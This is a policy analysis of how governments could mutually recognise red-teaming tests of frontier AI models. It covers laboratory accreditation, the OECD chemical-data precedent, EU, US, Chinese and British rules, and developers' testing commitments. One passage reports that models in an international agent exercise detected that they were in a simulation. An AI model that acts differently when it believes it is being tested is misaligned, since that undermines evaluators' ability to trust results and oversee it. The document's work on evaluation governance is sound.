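Regulators in other industries already have ways to trust a laboratory they have never visited. These begin with a common test guideline that every laboratory follows. A guideline for red-teaming could set the amount of effort, the level of access to the model and the criteria for success without prescribing the attacks.

The laboratory then has to show that it can follow the guideline. The international standard ISO/IEC 17025 sets out what a competent testing laboratory needs, including impartial management, qualified staff, validated methods, proper records and estimates of uncertainty. An accreditation body, usually one per country, sends assessors to check these requirements and accredits the laboratory for particular tests. Accreditation bodies also assess each other, and many have agreed to treat each other's accreditations as equivalent.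 A Japanese company can therefore use a report from an accredited German laboratory without having to check the body that accredited it.

Red-teaming fits this system awkwardly. Assessors can easily check whether a team keeps logs, protects secrets and declares its interests. It is much harder to check whether the team's method works, because finding no weaknesses proves little about either the model or the team. ISO/IEC 17025 allows laboratories to develop their own methods but requires them to validate those methods. To do this, a red team would need to try its method on a model with known weaknesses.

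Proficiency rounds serve this purpose in other fields. An organiser sends the same item to several laboratories, each tests it without seeing the others' results, and the organiser compares the results. A common score is

z = (x − X) / σ

where x is the laboratory's result, X is the accepted value and σ is the spread that the organiser considers tolerable. A score between −2 and 2 is satisfactory, and a score beyond −3 or 3 means that the laboratory has to find out what went wrong.

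The Network's pilot illustrates how this would work. Suppose an organiser had accepted 96 per cent as the right score on GSM8K and tolerated a spread of 1 percentage point. Singapore's first score of 89.9 would have given z = −6.1, and the laboratory would have had to investigate before anyone abroad relied on its work. Its corrected score would have given z = 0.2, and the British score z = −1.2. The pilot was not a real proficiency round, because the teams met every week and corrected their code together. That was a good way to learn, but the results don't show how well each team would have done alone.

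An organiser could compare human red teams by having each test the same reference model, in which the organiser has planted weaknesses. Suppose team A finds 8 of 10 and team B finds 4. If a new model has one weakness of similar difficulty, A would miss it about 20 per cent of the time and B about 60 per cent. A foreign regulator should therefore give much more weight to a report of no weaknesses if it comes from A. With only ten planted weaknesses, though, luck could explain much of the difference between the teams, so the organiser would need to plant more or run several rounds.

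A reference model can also show whether a laboratory's results drift over time. If the same team suddenly finds far fewer weaknesses in it, something has changed in the team or its software. Every laboratory must be able to run the model in exactly the same form, which favours a downloadable one. The organiser would have to replace the model regularly and keep the planted weaknesses secret, because testers will learn its weaknesses and skill against a model from 2024 may be a poor guide to skill against one from 2026.

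Laboratories also need a common report format. The most detailed guidance on this from within the Network is *What information should AI evaluators share?*, published by Canada's innovation ministry, ISED. It asks evaluators to state at least the purpose of the test and the kind of use it applies to, the method, the exact model and settings, the uncertainty and limits of the result, and any conflict of interest. If a language model judged the answers, evaluators should name its version, publish its instructions and explain how far people checked its judgments.

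In ISED's example, a model answers 83 of 100 questions correctly. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 74 to 89 per cent, so a second model that answers 87 correctly may not be any better. Two countries that exchanged scores without the intervals might rank the second model higher, unaware that the difference is too small to support a ranking.

ISED wants report templates to be flexible, because rigid ones could limit innovation or encourage developers to game the tests. But mutual recognition requires some compulsory fields. For example, a regulator cannot accept a foreign report that omits the model's version. A first page of compulsory fields, followed by free text, would meet both needs.

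All these parts help a government judge a foreign test, but they do not oblige it to accept one. Governments need a mutual recognition agreement to create that obligation.

### How chemical safety tests cross borders

Chemical regulators combined all these parts more than forty years ago. In the 1970s, a company wanting to sell a pesticide in several countries might have had to repeat the same animal tests for each country. Regulators had good reason to distrust each other's laboratories, because American inspectors had discovered that Industrial Bio-Test Laboratories, one of the largest testing firms in the United States, had falsified safety studies.

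In 1981 the OECD's members adopted a legally binding decision on the Mutual Acceptance of Data. A member has to accept chemical safety data from another member if the laboratory followed the OECD's Test Guidelines and its Principles of Good Laboratory Practice. Each Test Guideline describes a particular method. In the one for short-term toxicity in fish, for example, the laboratory normally exposes fish to a chemical for 96 hours and uses the deaths to estimate the concentration that kills half of them.

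Good Laboratory Practice covers how a laboratory works, whatever test method it uses. One named study director is responsible for the whole test and must approve a written plan before it starts. Staff who do not work on the study check its quality. The laboratory keeps the raw data so that others can reconstruct what happened, which also makes results harder to fabricate because many records would have to be faked consistently.

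A further OECD decision in 1989 required each member government to run a monitoring programme whose inspectors visit laboratories and audit individual studies. Inspectors from other countries periodically evaluate these programmes. If a French regulator doubts a Korean study, it can ask the Korean authority to audit it instead of sending its own inspectors.

The duty to accept covers only the data. A government may read the same fish study as its neighbour and ban a chemical that the neighbour permits. States were probably willing to sign because, although they gave up the right to demand a duplicate test, they could still decide which chemicals to permit. Countries outside the OECD have been able to join since 1997 if their monitoring programmes pass an evaluation, and India, South Africa and Singapore are among those that have.

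In 2019 the OECD estimated that its work on chemicals, which centres on mutual acceptance, saved governments and companies more than €300 million a year. Mutual acceptance also spares many animals from repeat tests.

| Part of the system | Chemicals | Red-teaming of frontier models |
|---|---|---|
| Method | OECD Test Guidelines | An ISO/IEC draft that leaves effort and success criteria open |
| Conduct of the laboratory | Good Laboratory Practice | Voluntary guidance from the Network and national agencies |
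| Inspection of laboratories | National monitoring programmes | None specific to red-teaming |
| Check on the inspectors | Evaluation by foreign inspectors | None |
| Duty to accept data | Legally binding decision of 1981 | None |

### Where the comparison with chemicals breaks down

A chemical stays the same, so a sound 1995 study of its effects on fish can still be useful today, but developers may change an AI model every month. If a test takes six weeks and the developer releases an update every four, foreign regulators will receive reports about a version that has already been replaced. Chemical laboratories record the batch and purity of each sample, and a red team could record a digital fingerprint of the model's files, which would change if anyone altered them. For a closed model, though, usually only the developer can produce the fingerprint, and it would not cover filters that run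 outside the model. An inspector would have to check that the tested system was the one on sale.

An agreement would also need a rule for small updates to a model, because otherwise the duty to accept a test result would either end with every update or extend to versions the testers had never seen. For example, the original team could repeat part of its test on the new version, and foreign governments could continue to accept the earlier result if the two results differed by no more than chance would explain.

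Unlike fish in a toxicity test, the models in the agent exercise sometimes showed that they had detected the simulation. Graders noticed at least two such cases for one model and five for the other in English alone, and sometimes the simulated tools had not revealed this. A foreign regulator therefore needs the transcripts as well as the score.

The OECD can publish its test methods in full because a manufacturer cannot make a pesticide pass the fish toxicity test without making it less poisonous to fish. Red teams have to keep many of their attacks secret, so governments would have to trust tests they could not fully read.

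The most important difference is that a second red team may find something the first one missed, whereas a second fish test by another competent laboratory adds little, so skipping it saves money with almost no downside. If two independent teams each have a 60 per cent chance of finding a particular weakness, one team will miss it 40 per cent of the time, but both will miss it only 16 per cent of the time. Mutual recognition would therefore make dangerous failures harder to find if it meant that one country tested and all the others stopped.

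Governments could accept each other's routine tests and use the time they save to test for different attacks. The United Kingdom, for instance, might accept a Japanese test of an agent's resistance to data leaks and assign its own specialists to cyberattack tests. The same total effort would then cover more types of attack.

Computer security certification is a closer precedent for red-teaming, because laboratories examine products partly by attacking them, but it is less encouraging. Under the Common Criteria Recognition Arrangement, about thirty countries accept each other's security certificates for products such as smart cards and firewalls. Since 2014, they have generally had to recognise certificates only for fairly basic levels of scrutiny, unless countries have agreed on detailed requirements for that type of product. Governments evidently trusted foreign laboratories to complete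 a checklist more readily than they trusted their skill at breaking in. An agreement on AI would probably start with simple, repeatable tests, while countries kept the hardest safeguard tests national for longer.

The rules for conduct and inspection transfer best from chemical testing to AI. Even if the model changes, a named person can be responsible for a red-team test, staff from outside the team can check it, and inspectors can compare the published summary with the original logs.

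### Secrets, priorities and the law

Some tests have to remain secret. A government that tests whether a model can help build a nuclear weapon may use classified questions, and even its allies may not be allowed to see them. ISED recommends that evaluators in such cases explain how they built and validated their test material, describe it in general terms and perhaps provide harmless examples. They could also run the secret test on several older models that other countries already know well. If the test ranked a weak model above a much stronger one, other governments would have reason to doubt it even without seeing the questions.

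ISED names three audiences for test results: the developer, the public, and trusted bodies such as governments and the Network's members. Trusted bodies may receive sensitive information under suitable controls. They matter most for mutual recognition because they need more than the public summary to decide whether to accept a test. A government outside this group would have to accept foreign results largely on trust or do without them.

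Developers also worry about secrets, because every additional institute that holds their internal documents or unreleased models could leak them. This gives them a reason to support recognition of foreign tests, since one institute with deep access is a smaller risk than ten. They would still want to know what that institute may share with others. The OECD's members faced the same concern and in 1983 adopted separate recommendations on the ownership of chemical safety data and the exchange of confidential information.

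Governments want different things from testing. In February 2026 NIST announced that CAISI would continue to "advocate for U.S. interests" in the Network, as well as for rigorous measurement. Other members presumably advocate for their own interests too, though less openly. A government might hesitate to accept a rival country's test of its leading company's model, or suspect a foreign institute of being lenient with companies from its own country. Foreign inspectors could reduce this suspicion, but only if governments let them observe the testing.

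Differences over priorities are easier to handle. Countries could agree on a common core of tests, such as those for cyberattacks and dangerous weapons, and let each country add tests for its own languages and concerns. India could then accept a foreign cyber test and run its own test for caste bias. China might take part in some of this work. It is outside the Network, but Chinese organisations were partners in both of Singapore's challenges.

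Testers also face legal risks, which differ between countries. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) note in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* that researchers who probe models may lose their accounts or receive legal threats. Some have called for a "safe harbour" to protect those who test in good faith, but one developer's permission may not be enough if the test passes through another company's servers in another country. Possessing the results can also be a legal risk. In Britain, for instance, it can be an offence to possess information useful to a terrorist without a reasonable excuse, so an institute there would want a clear legal basis before it accepted a foreign test log containing such information. A recognition agreement would have to protect both the people who run a test and the people abroad who check it.

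### Countries without a capable institute

Most countries have no institute that could test a frontier model. They would gain the most from mutual recognition, because it would let them use other countries' test results. They would still need a few experts who could read the reports critically, but employing them would cost far less than running a laboratory.

The danger is that a few countries would decide what everyone else learns. Adan and colleagues examined the roles of all ten members in the Network's three exercises and found that the institutes that led each exercise also ran the models. Kenya, the only African member, graded answers in the multilingual exercise and later designed ten fraud tasks for the agent exercise. Its staff co-wrote the report, but there is no record that Kenya ran a model itself. Adan and colleagues therefore distinguish between contributing to a test and being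 able to repeat it independently.

Research on twelve African evaluation projects from 2022 to 2025 found a similar pattern. African researchers often supplied data, languages and tasks, while foreign institutions controlled the computers and the rules of the evaluation. Researchers who designed a test but did not control the resources it needed were at most partly independent. For example, a provider could end a project by withdrawing computing credits, without objecting to its findings.

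Adan and colleagues want access to come with control over priorities, methods, publication and the continuity of the work. A recognition agreement could provide some of this by letting members share a regional laboratory with guaranteed funding, and by giving a country that accepts foreign tests the right to request one in its own language. The OECD's rules for chemicals let a country outside the original group become a full participant once its inspection programme passes an evaluation. Under a similar arrangement for AI, Kenya would also need a secure supply of computing power and access to the models.

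## Which national laws and programmes call for red-teaming, and what can they enforce?

Of the European Union, the United States, China and Britain, only the EU legally requires developers of the most capable models to red-team them for severe risks. China also requires tests before release and sets exact pass marks, but the tests mainly cover the content of a chatbot's answers. California makes developers publish how they test, and New York will do the same from January 2027. The American and British governments test models only if the developers agree.

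### How a voluntary standard gains force

A finished ISO/IEC standard on red-teaming would not be binding by itself, but a country could make it enforceable through its own law. Suppose a developer stops after 100 of the 240 hours of testing in the invented protocol. If a statute requires the protocol, the developer has broken the law. If the law only presumes that developers who follow the protocol comply, the developer can still try to convince the regulator that its 100 hours were as good. If the government makes the protocol a condition of its contracts, the developer loses the government as a customer.

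A statute that names a particular edition of a standard goes out of date when that edition does, while one that names "the latest edition" lets an unelected standards body decide part of the law. A presumption of compliance for developers who follow the standard leaves others free to use something better, but the regulator then needs enough expertise to judge the alternative. The first version of California's SB 813, from 2025, used a similar idea. The state's attorney general would designate private bodies to certify models, and a certificate would give the developer some protection in lawsuits brought by people the model harmed.

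Contract conditions apply only to companies that want to sell to the government, but they can set expectations across a market. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) cites California's certification framework for companies that sell AI to the state as an example of this. The firm also expects voluntary federal testing to become a standard of care if most of the industry takes part. In a negligence case, a court asks what a reasonably careful company would have done. If the five largest American developers all submitted their models for testing before release, a sixth that had refused would struggle to show that it had been reasonably careful. This is a prediction about how courts might reason, and a developer could not rely on it in advance.

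### What the EU requires

Article 55 of the EU AI Act applies to "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", roughly the Act's term for frontier models. The Act presumes a model belongs to this group if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations. The people who drafted the detailed safety rules wrote on artificialintelligenceact.eu that they had assumed only about 5 to 15 providers would have to follow them. They also doubted that the threshold would remain suitable.

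Since 2 August 2025, these companies have had to evaluate their models "in accordance with standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art". This includes conducting and documenting adversarial testing to identify and reduce systemic risks. The Act makes red-teaming compulsory and calls for a common method, but it doesn't name one. Before the duty took effect, Paskov, Berglund and Smith (2024) pointed out that the EU was mandating evaluations although no standards existed to promote their quality.

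Article 55 allows for this gap by letting developers rely on a code of practice to show that they comply until a harmonised standard is available. A harmonised standard is a European standard adopted at the Commission's request, and developers who follow one will be presumed to comply with the duties it covers. Developers who use neither must show the Commission that they have other adequate means of complying. The ISO/IEC draft would not create this presumption by itself, but European standards bodies can adopt international texts as their own, which is the most direct legal route from an international red-teaming standard to a binding duty.

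### What the Code of Practice adds

The safety and security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) now serves in place of the missing standard. It lists red-teaming as one possible evaluation method and requires some open-ended testing for unexpected behaviour. Signatories must also test their safeguards adversarially, and the more their case for releasing a model depends on those safeguards, the more thorough the testing must be. The chapter specifies more of a red-teaming procedure than any of the seven international texts.

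| Matter | Rule in the Code | What the developer still decides |
|---|---|---|
| Harm | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyber attacks; harmful manipulation | Which further risks to add |
| Assumed attacker | Testers match the skills of the attackers in the risk scenario | The scenario |
| Access | Where appropriate, the version with the fewest safeguards and the model's written reasoning | What is appropriate |
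| Effort | Adequate time; 20 business days or more suits most evaluations | How much of that time goes into attacks |
| Testers | Relevant expertise, for example a doctorate or three years' experience; outside evaluators too, with exceptions | Whom to appoint |
| Acceptable risk | Measurable levels, with a safety margin | Where the levels lie |
| Report | Results, scoring, elicitation and sample answers, sent to the AI Office | Which evaluations are relevant |

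Appendix 3 adds three scientific requirements. Internal validity means a result reflects the model and not a fault in the test, such as the wrongly named file in the Network's agent exercise. External validity means the result also indicates how the model would behave outside the test. Reproducibility means someone who repeats the evaluation gets the same result. Paskov and colleagues had proposed these three and a fourth, portability, which broadly means other people can run the evaluation in other settings. The Code leaves out portability, so a developer can satisfy the appendix with a test that works only on its own systems, which is of little use to a foreign institute that wants to run it too.

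A developer need not use outside evaluators in two cases. The first is when it searches early, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, and still cannot appoint anybody qualified. It must then account for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable. The second is when the new model is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one. To qualify, the new model must score no higher on light benchmarks, apart from negligible or harmless differences, and the developer must know of no other reason to expect materially more risk. This second exception spares developers from repeating a full test for every small update, but the developer makes the comparison itself, and light benchmarks may miss an ability that only appears with a large budget.

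Before releasing a model, each signatory sends a report on it to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. The report must describe how the developer conducted and scored its evaluations, what resources the testers had, and why the remaining risk is acceptable. It must also include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and more if the office asks. Five samples are enough to show what a test looked like but too few to check its scoring. If a judge graded 5 per cent of the answers wrongly, five random samples would contain no error about 77 per cent of the time.

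Under the Code, signatories may proceed with a model only if they find its risk acceptable. Otherwise, they have to hold back, restrict or withdraw the model, improve its safeguards and assess it again. This is stricter than anything in the Paris Declaration, but each company sets its own limit for acceptable risk. Two companies could therefore find the same weakness and make opposite decisions while both following the Code.

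After release, signatories must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to their most capable models, with exceptions for similarly safe models. Signatories may not retaliate against evaluators who respect certain conditions, or normally delay publication of the findings by more than 30 business days. This gives outside researchers in Europe something close to the safe harbour that many have asked for.

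Samwald and colleagues acknowledge that following the Code is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the Act, and that signatories may be able to rely on international standards where these cover the Code's provisions. If the Network or ISO agreed on rules for effort and retesting, a developer could use them in Europe without waiting for a new European law.

### Who signed, and what the Commission has done

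*Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta did not sign. Article 55 still requires Meta to test its models if they carry systemic risk, but the company must prove compliance in another way. Google and xAI did not sign the Paris Declaration, but they have accepted more detailed testing rules in Europe than it contains.

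The EU AI Act's red-teaming duty applied for a year before anyone could enforce it. Since 2 August 2026, the AI Office has been able to request technical documentation, run its own evaluations, demand corrective steps and issue fines (Help Net Security, *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*, 2026). The Commission can also restrict a model's access to the European market (Stan, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, 2026). The maximum fine is €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. The Act also allows a fine for refusing the Commission access to a model for evaluation, whereas UK AISI relies on developers to grant access voluntarily.

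Corrective orders may be more effective than fines. Edwin Weijdema of the software company Veeam, quoted in Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026), expects them to outnumber major fines in the first year. He thinks an order to stop using a system until someone proves it complies could hurt more than a single fine. That seems right for a developer about to launch a model.

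The AI Office also depends on people who know how a test was done. Employees and contractors can report a developer anonymously through a secure inbox. Companies that build products on another developer's model can complain to the office about that developer. The general complaints form doesn't cover the duties of model developers, so the public cannot use it to report that a company skipped its red-teaming.

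The office first used its powers in August, when it sent formal requests for information. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* (2026) dates them to 29 August. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents AI providers, gives 24 August in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. His date is probably right, because he quotes the title of the request. One set of questions concerned safety, security, monitoring after release and independent external evaluations. More than 30 companies received another set, about copyright and their training data. If the answers are insufficient, the office can evaluate a model itself.

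*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission later asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many safety incidents they had had, how these affected the EU, and what the companies had changed afterwards. No fine, recall or finding of a breach over red-teaming was publicly known by early December 2026. Four months is a short time for such an investigation, so the lack of a decision is weak evidence of whether the Commission will make one.

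Two weaknesses could still limit enforcement. In an open letter described by Uuk, three civil-society groups, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, argue that the most demanding duties rely on what developers declare about themselves. They want the EU to build the capacity to verify evaluation results and other claims. The second weakness is political pressure. Soares reports that after the EU announced an €890 million fine against Google under a different law, Donald Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and warned of "a very big price". The Commission has to consider that threat when it decides whether to punish an American developer.

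*EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock* (Rijo, 2026) describes draft procedural rules under which any of six investigative steps would restart the AI Office's five-year period for imposing a fine, up to a limit of ten years. A developer could then have to account for a red-team test long after retiring the model, which is a good reason to keep complete logs.

### What the US government can ask for

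No US federal law requires developers to test frontier models. The government relies instead on agreements between developers and CAISI. OpenAI and Anthropic first signed in 2024, and Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed on 5 May 2026. Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic had renegotiated their agreements to fit the Trump administration's priorities.

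The agreements allow CAISI to evaluate models before and after release. CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May, including some of unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers frequently provide versions with reduced or no safeguards, experts from other agencies can take part, and the agreements support tests in classified settings. This is better access than most outside testers get. But the agreements' stated purpose is to encourage "voluntary product improvements", and they give CAISI no power to delay a release, even after a worrying report.

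CAISI is fragile. Congress has never established it by law. The Associated Press article *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (ABC News, 2026) reports that the centre had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. Other governments therefore currently have little public evidence from the centre to use. Its budget of $10 million a year is about an eighth of its British counterpart's. Two former officials told the Associated Press that staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that the White House could alter or mute findings to suit the industry, while others think the connection could bring the centre more influence and money.

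A second voluntary programme covers hacking ability. In an executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, Trump told agencies to develop a classified process for measuring models' cyber capabilities. The director of the NSA decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then give the government access for up to 30 days before they release such a model to other trusted partners. An official said in August that the framework was complete and talks on the next steps had begun (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*).

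The 30 days are a maximum, so a developer that offers two days stays within the framework. The EU's Code describes 20 business days as a sensible minimum for most evaluations. The order also rules out using these provisions to require a licence or approval before release. It mainly covers capability, so it doesn't establish whether a model's safeguards would stop an attacker.

Secrecy limits what this programme can contribute to an international standard. Ropes & Gray point out that developers may not know in advance whether their models meet the classified threshold. Foreign companies may also hesitate to hand a model to an American intelligence agency, and their governments may object. An institute in Paris or Tokyo also can't repeat the test, because the questions are secret.

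### What the states require

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires publication more than testing. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and its heaviest duties apply to those with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish a framework explaining how they assess catastrophic risks and incorporate national and international standards and industry best practice. When they release a new model, they must also publish summaries of their risk assessments and state how far they involved outside evaluators.

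SB 53 requires large developers to follow their own published frameworks, and California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. The law doesn't require outside evaluators or prescribe a red-teaming method, but a promise of red-teaming becomes enforceable once a company writes it into its framework. However, a precise promise creates more legal risk than a vague one, because a company can break a promise of ten days of external red-teaming much more easily than a promise of "appropriate testing". A shared standard would help, because a company that pledged in its framework to follow it would be committing to something definite.

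New York's amended RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, resembles California's SB 53. Large developers must publish and follow a safety framework and report serious incidents within 72 hours. Penalties can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Like California, New York lets developers choose their tests and does not require an outside audit. Legislators in other states have also considered bills on frontier models, including SB 315 in Illinois.

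These penalties are small for the companies concerned. For a company with revenue of $500 million, the smallest that the main duties cover, a $1 million fine is 0.2 per cent of revenue. The EU's maximum is at least 3 per cent. Fines for several violations could add up, and bad publicity may matter more than the money, but a developer that wanted to save three weeks before an important launch could easily afford the fine.

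Whether these state laws survive depends on Congress. *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026), from the US telecommunications news site Broadband Breakfast, covers the federal attempts to override them. In December 2025, Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. In March 2026, the White House proposed that states "should not be permitted to regulate AI development", as quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *White House moves to strip California and other states of AI regulation* (2026). In July, the Federal Trade Commission sought comments on a statement that federal rules already override some state laws. None of these is a statute, and *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that Congress had not passed a comprehensive statute by 2 December.

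Two bills show what could replace the state laws. The first, a draft from June 2026 by the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, would have stopped states from regulating how companies build AI for three years. In exchange, large developers would have had to hire licensed independent auditors every six months, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day. According to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026), the draft would also have established CAISI in law, with $300 million over three years, about ten times its present annual budget. The auditors would have checked whether a company followed its safety plan rather than attacking its model, so an audit could confirm that a red-team test took place without revealing whether the test was any good.

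In July, Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act, which covers developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations. It would have barred states from imposing new duties on developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, where states have been active. Trahan has since proposed letting stricter state laws survive (Broadband Breakfast, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026). *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Obernolte has not yet agreed to the changes and that the Democrats won both chambers in November, which improves the chances of Trahan's version but doesn't guarantee that Trump would sign it.

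The industry's case for a single federal law is strongest where state requirements conflict. Matt Schruers, who heads a technology trade association, told the panel described by Keith that companies need a consistent standard across all 50 states and that inconsistent rules burden smaller businesses most. This argument applies only weakly to SB 53 and the RAISE Act so far, because the two are similar and their thresholds are high. It would become stronger if each state prescribed its own red-teaming method. A federal law might still let states set conditions for their own purchases, because both the White House proposal and the FRONTIER Act make an exception for these.

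### China's numerical pass marks

China's rules are the most specific. The Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since August 2023, require companies to carry out a security assessment and file their algorithms with the authorities if they offer the Chinese public a service that can influence opinion or mobilise people. The measures do not cover models that a company develops or uses without offering them to the public, even dangerous ones.

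The national cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, describes the assessment in *Basic Security Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Service* (2024). A provider needs a bank of at least 2,000 test questions on 31 risks, from violations of "core socialist values" to discrimination and infringement of trade secrets. Human reviewers check the model's answers to at least 1,000 of these questions, and at least 90 per cent must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95 per cent of a sample of questions it should not answer, and no more than 5 per cent of a sample it should answer. The last rule sensibly prevents a developer from passing with a model that refuses almost everything.

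A national standard, GB/T 45654, replaced this document in November 2025. The "T" marks it as recommended, not compulsory. But a company that wants to offer a chatbot to the public must satisfy the regulator, and the standard describes how to do that. Chinese regulators have therefore given a nominally voluntary test force in practice, though no statute mentions it.

Such a test is easy to repeat and compare, but like any fixed list, it can miss attacks that aren't on it. A model could also give unacceptable answers to 100 of 1,000 questions and still pass. That may be tolerable for clumsy political answers, but not for instructions that help somebody build a weapon. The provider may do the assessment itself or hire another organisation, and no rule requires a team to spend weeks looking for new attacks. If a provider breaks the measures, the authorities can apply penalties from other laws,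 issue warnings, order corrections or suspend the service.

TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework* (2024; second version 2025) comes closer to the subject of the Paris Declaration. It covers severe risks that other governments most want to measure, including misuse for nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and loss of human control over AI. But the framework is only general guidance, without numerical pass marks like those that China's chatbot rules set for acceptable content.

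### Britain's institute without a statute

Britain has one of the most capable public testers, UK AISI, but no frontier AI law. In July 2024, the government said it would seek to legislate for developers of the most powerful models, but it had not introduced a bill by autumn 2026. UK AISI can therefore tell a developer about a serious weakness it finds, but it cannot order a fix, a second test or a delay.

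Developers may share more with an institute that cannot fine them, and the institute can change its methods without waiting for Parliament. But these advantages last only while developers choose to cooperate, and a company that expects its model to fail testing has the least reason to cooperate.

### Could one red-team report satisfy several regimes?

Suppose a developer spends two days red-teaming a frontier model before releasing it everywhere. In the EU, that would be far shorter than the period described as appropriate in the Code, and the AI Office could demand an explanation, test the model itself and order changes. In California, the developer would have broken the law only if it had promised more in its own framework. In China, the two days would hardly matter as long as the model passed the question test. The US and British governments could do nothing under their testing programmes.

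| Regime | Duty | Who tests | Regulator | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Evaluate models, including adversarial testing | The developer; under the Code, usually outside evaluators too | The Commission's AI Office | Up to 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher; market restrictions |
| CAISI agreements | None in law; developers agree to give access | CAISI and other agencies | None | None |
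| US framework of August 2026 | None in law; voluntary tests of hacking ability | Federal agencies, with the NSA deciding which models count | None | None |
| California, SB 53 | Publish a safety framework, follow it and report assessments | The developer | State attorney general | Up to $1 million per violation |
| New York, RAISE Act, from 2027 | Publish a safety framework, follow it and report incidents | The developer | State attorney general and financial regulator | Up to $1 million, then $3 million |
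| China, Interim Measures | Security assessment and filing for many public services | The provider or an organisation it hires | Cyberspace Administration | Warnings, corrections, suspension, penalties under other laws |
| Britain | None in law; developers agree to give access | UK AISI | None | None |

One thorough round of testing could supply most of the evidence for regulators in the EU, California and New York. The report for the EU's AI Office has to be the most detailed, and a developer could draw California's public summary from it. The developer would first have to check that the test covered the relevant harms. California's definition of catastrophic risk requires more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion in damage, and is limited to certain causes, while the EU's list includes large-scale manipulation that might injure nobody. The developer could not publish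 the full EU report, because it might reveal trade secrets or help attackers.

The same report would not be enough for Chinese regulators, who need results from their own kind of question bank, or for the NSA, whose questions the developer cannot see. In the UK, it would be useful background for a voluntary test. Even regulators in the EU and California could read the same log and ask for further tests, because none of these regimes obliges a regulator to accept a foreign result.

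The most practical solution would be for the developer to keep one complete test log and use it to prepare a different report for each authority. The log would have to meet the strictest requirement on each point, such as the EU's on access and scoring. It would also have to record the hours spent, the attempts made and the rule for when to stop testing, which none of the laws yet requires.

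## Have developers kept their voluntary testing commitments?

Leading developers have mostly kept the promises that outsiders can check by looking for a published document, but there is much less evidence about how well they test. Of 16 companies that promised the White House they would red-team their models, only two had published evidence by the end of 2024 that their tests covered all the risks on the agreed list. Just over half of the Seoul signatories had published a safety framework soon after the deadline. Four large developers have since weakened or dropped limits they had set for themselves, though in 2026 three of the four also halted training or held back models.

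### What the companies could show for their 2023 promises

In July 2023 the Biden White House obtained eight promises from seven AI companies. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. The first promise was to red-team models internally and externally, with significant attention to weapons, cyber attacks, models' ability to use tools and copy themselves, and social harms such as bias.

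*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) split the eight promises into 30 yes-or-no questions and scored all 16 companies on each. A company earned a point only if it had itself published sufficient evidence by 31 December 2024. Leaks and press reports did not count. Two researchers independently scored every company and agreed on 75.6 per cent of the 480 scores. The whole team settled the rest by discussion.

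The companies scored 53 per cent on average, with OpenAI highest at 83 per cent and Apple lowest at 13 per cent. Their average score for red-teaming was 35 per cent.

| Part of the red-teaming promise | Companies with public evidence | Which companies |
|---|---|---|
| Internal red-teaming | 7 of 16 | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI |
| External red-teaming | 8 of 16 | Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Scale AI, Stability AI |
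| Coverage of all the listed risks | 2 of 16 | Anthropic, OpenAI |

The average is low partly because of who signed. Some of the 16 companies, such as Salesforce and Palantir, mainly sell software to businesses and governments and are not known for frontier models. The six that belonged to the Frontier Model Forum at the time earned 12 of their 18 possible points for red-teaming, or 67 per cent. The other ten earned 5 of 30, or 17 per cent. The 67 per cent figure is more relevant to an international agreement because the Forum members are the developers that matter most to it.

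Developers made a separate promise to publish the results. Google and Meta each earned points for internal and external red-teaming, but neither earned the point for reporting on the adversarial tests it used to decide whether a model was fit for release. Outsiders could therefore learn that these tests took place, but not how they affected the decision.

These scores measure what companies disclosed, so their actual conduct may have been better or worse. A company that tested thoroughly but published nothing scored zero. One that described a brief exercise with a few outsiders could get the same point as one that had hired specialists for months, because the White House did not specify how much red-teaming it wanted. Wang and colleagues also disagreed with some companies' claims. Salesforce, for example, cited its reward scheme for people who report security flaws, but had not stated that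 the scheme covered its AI systems.

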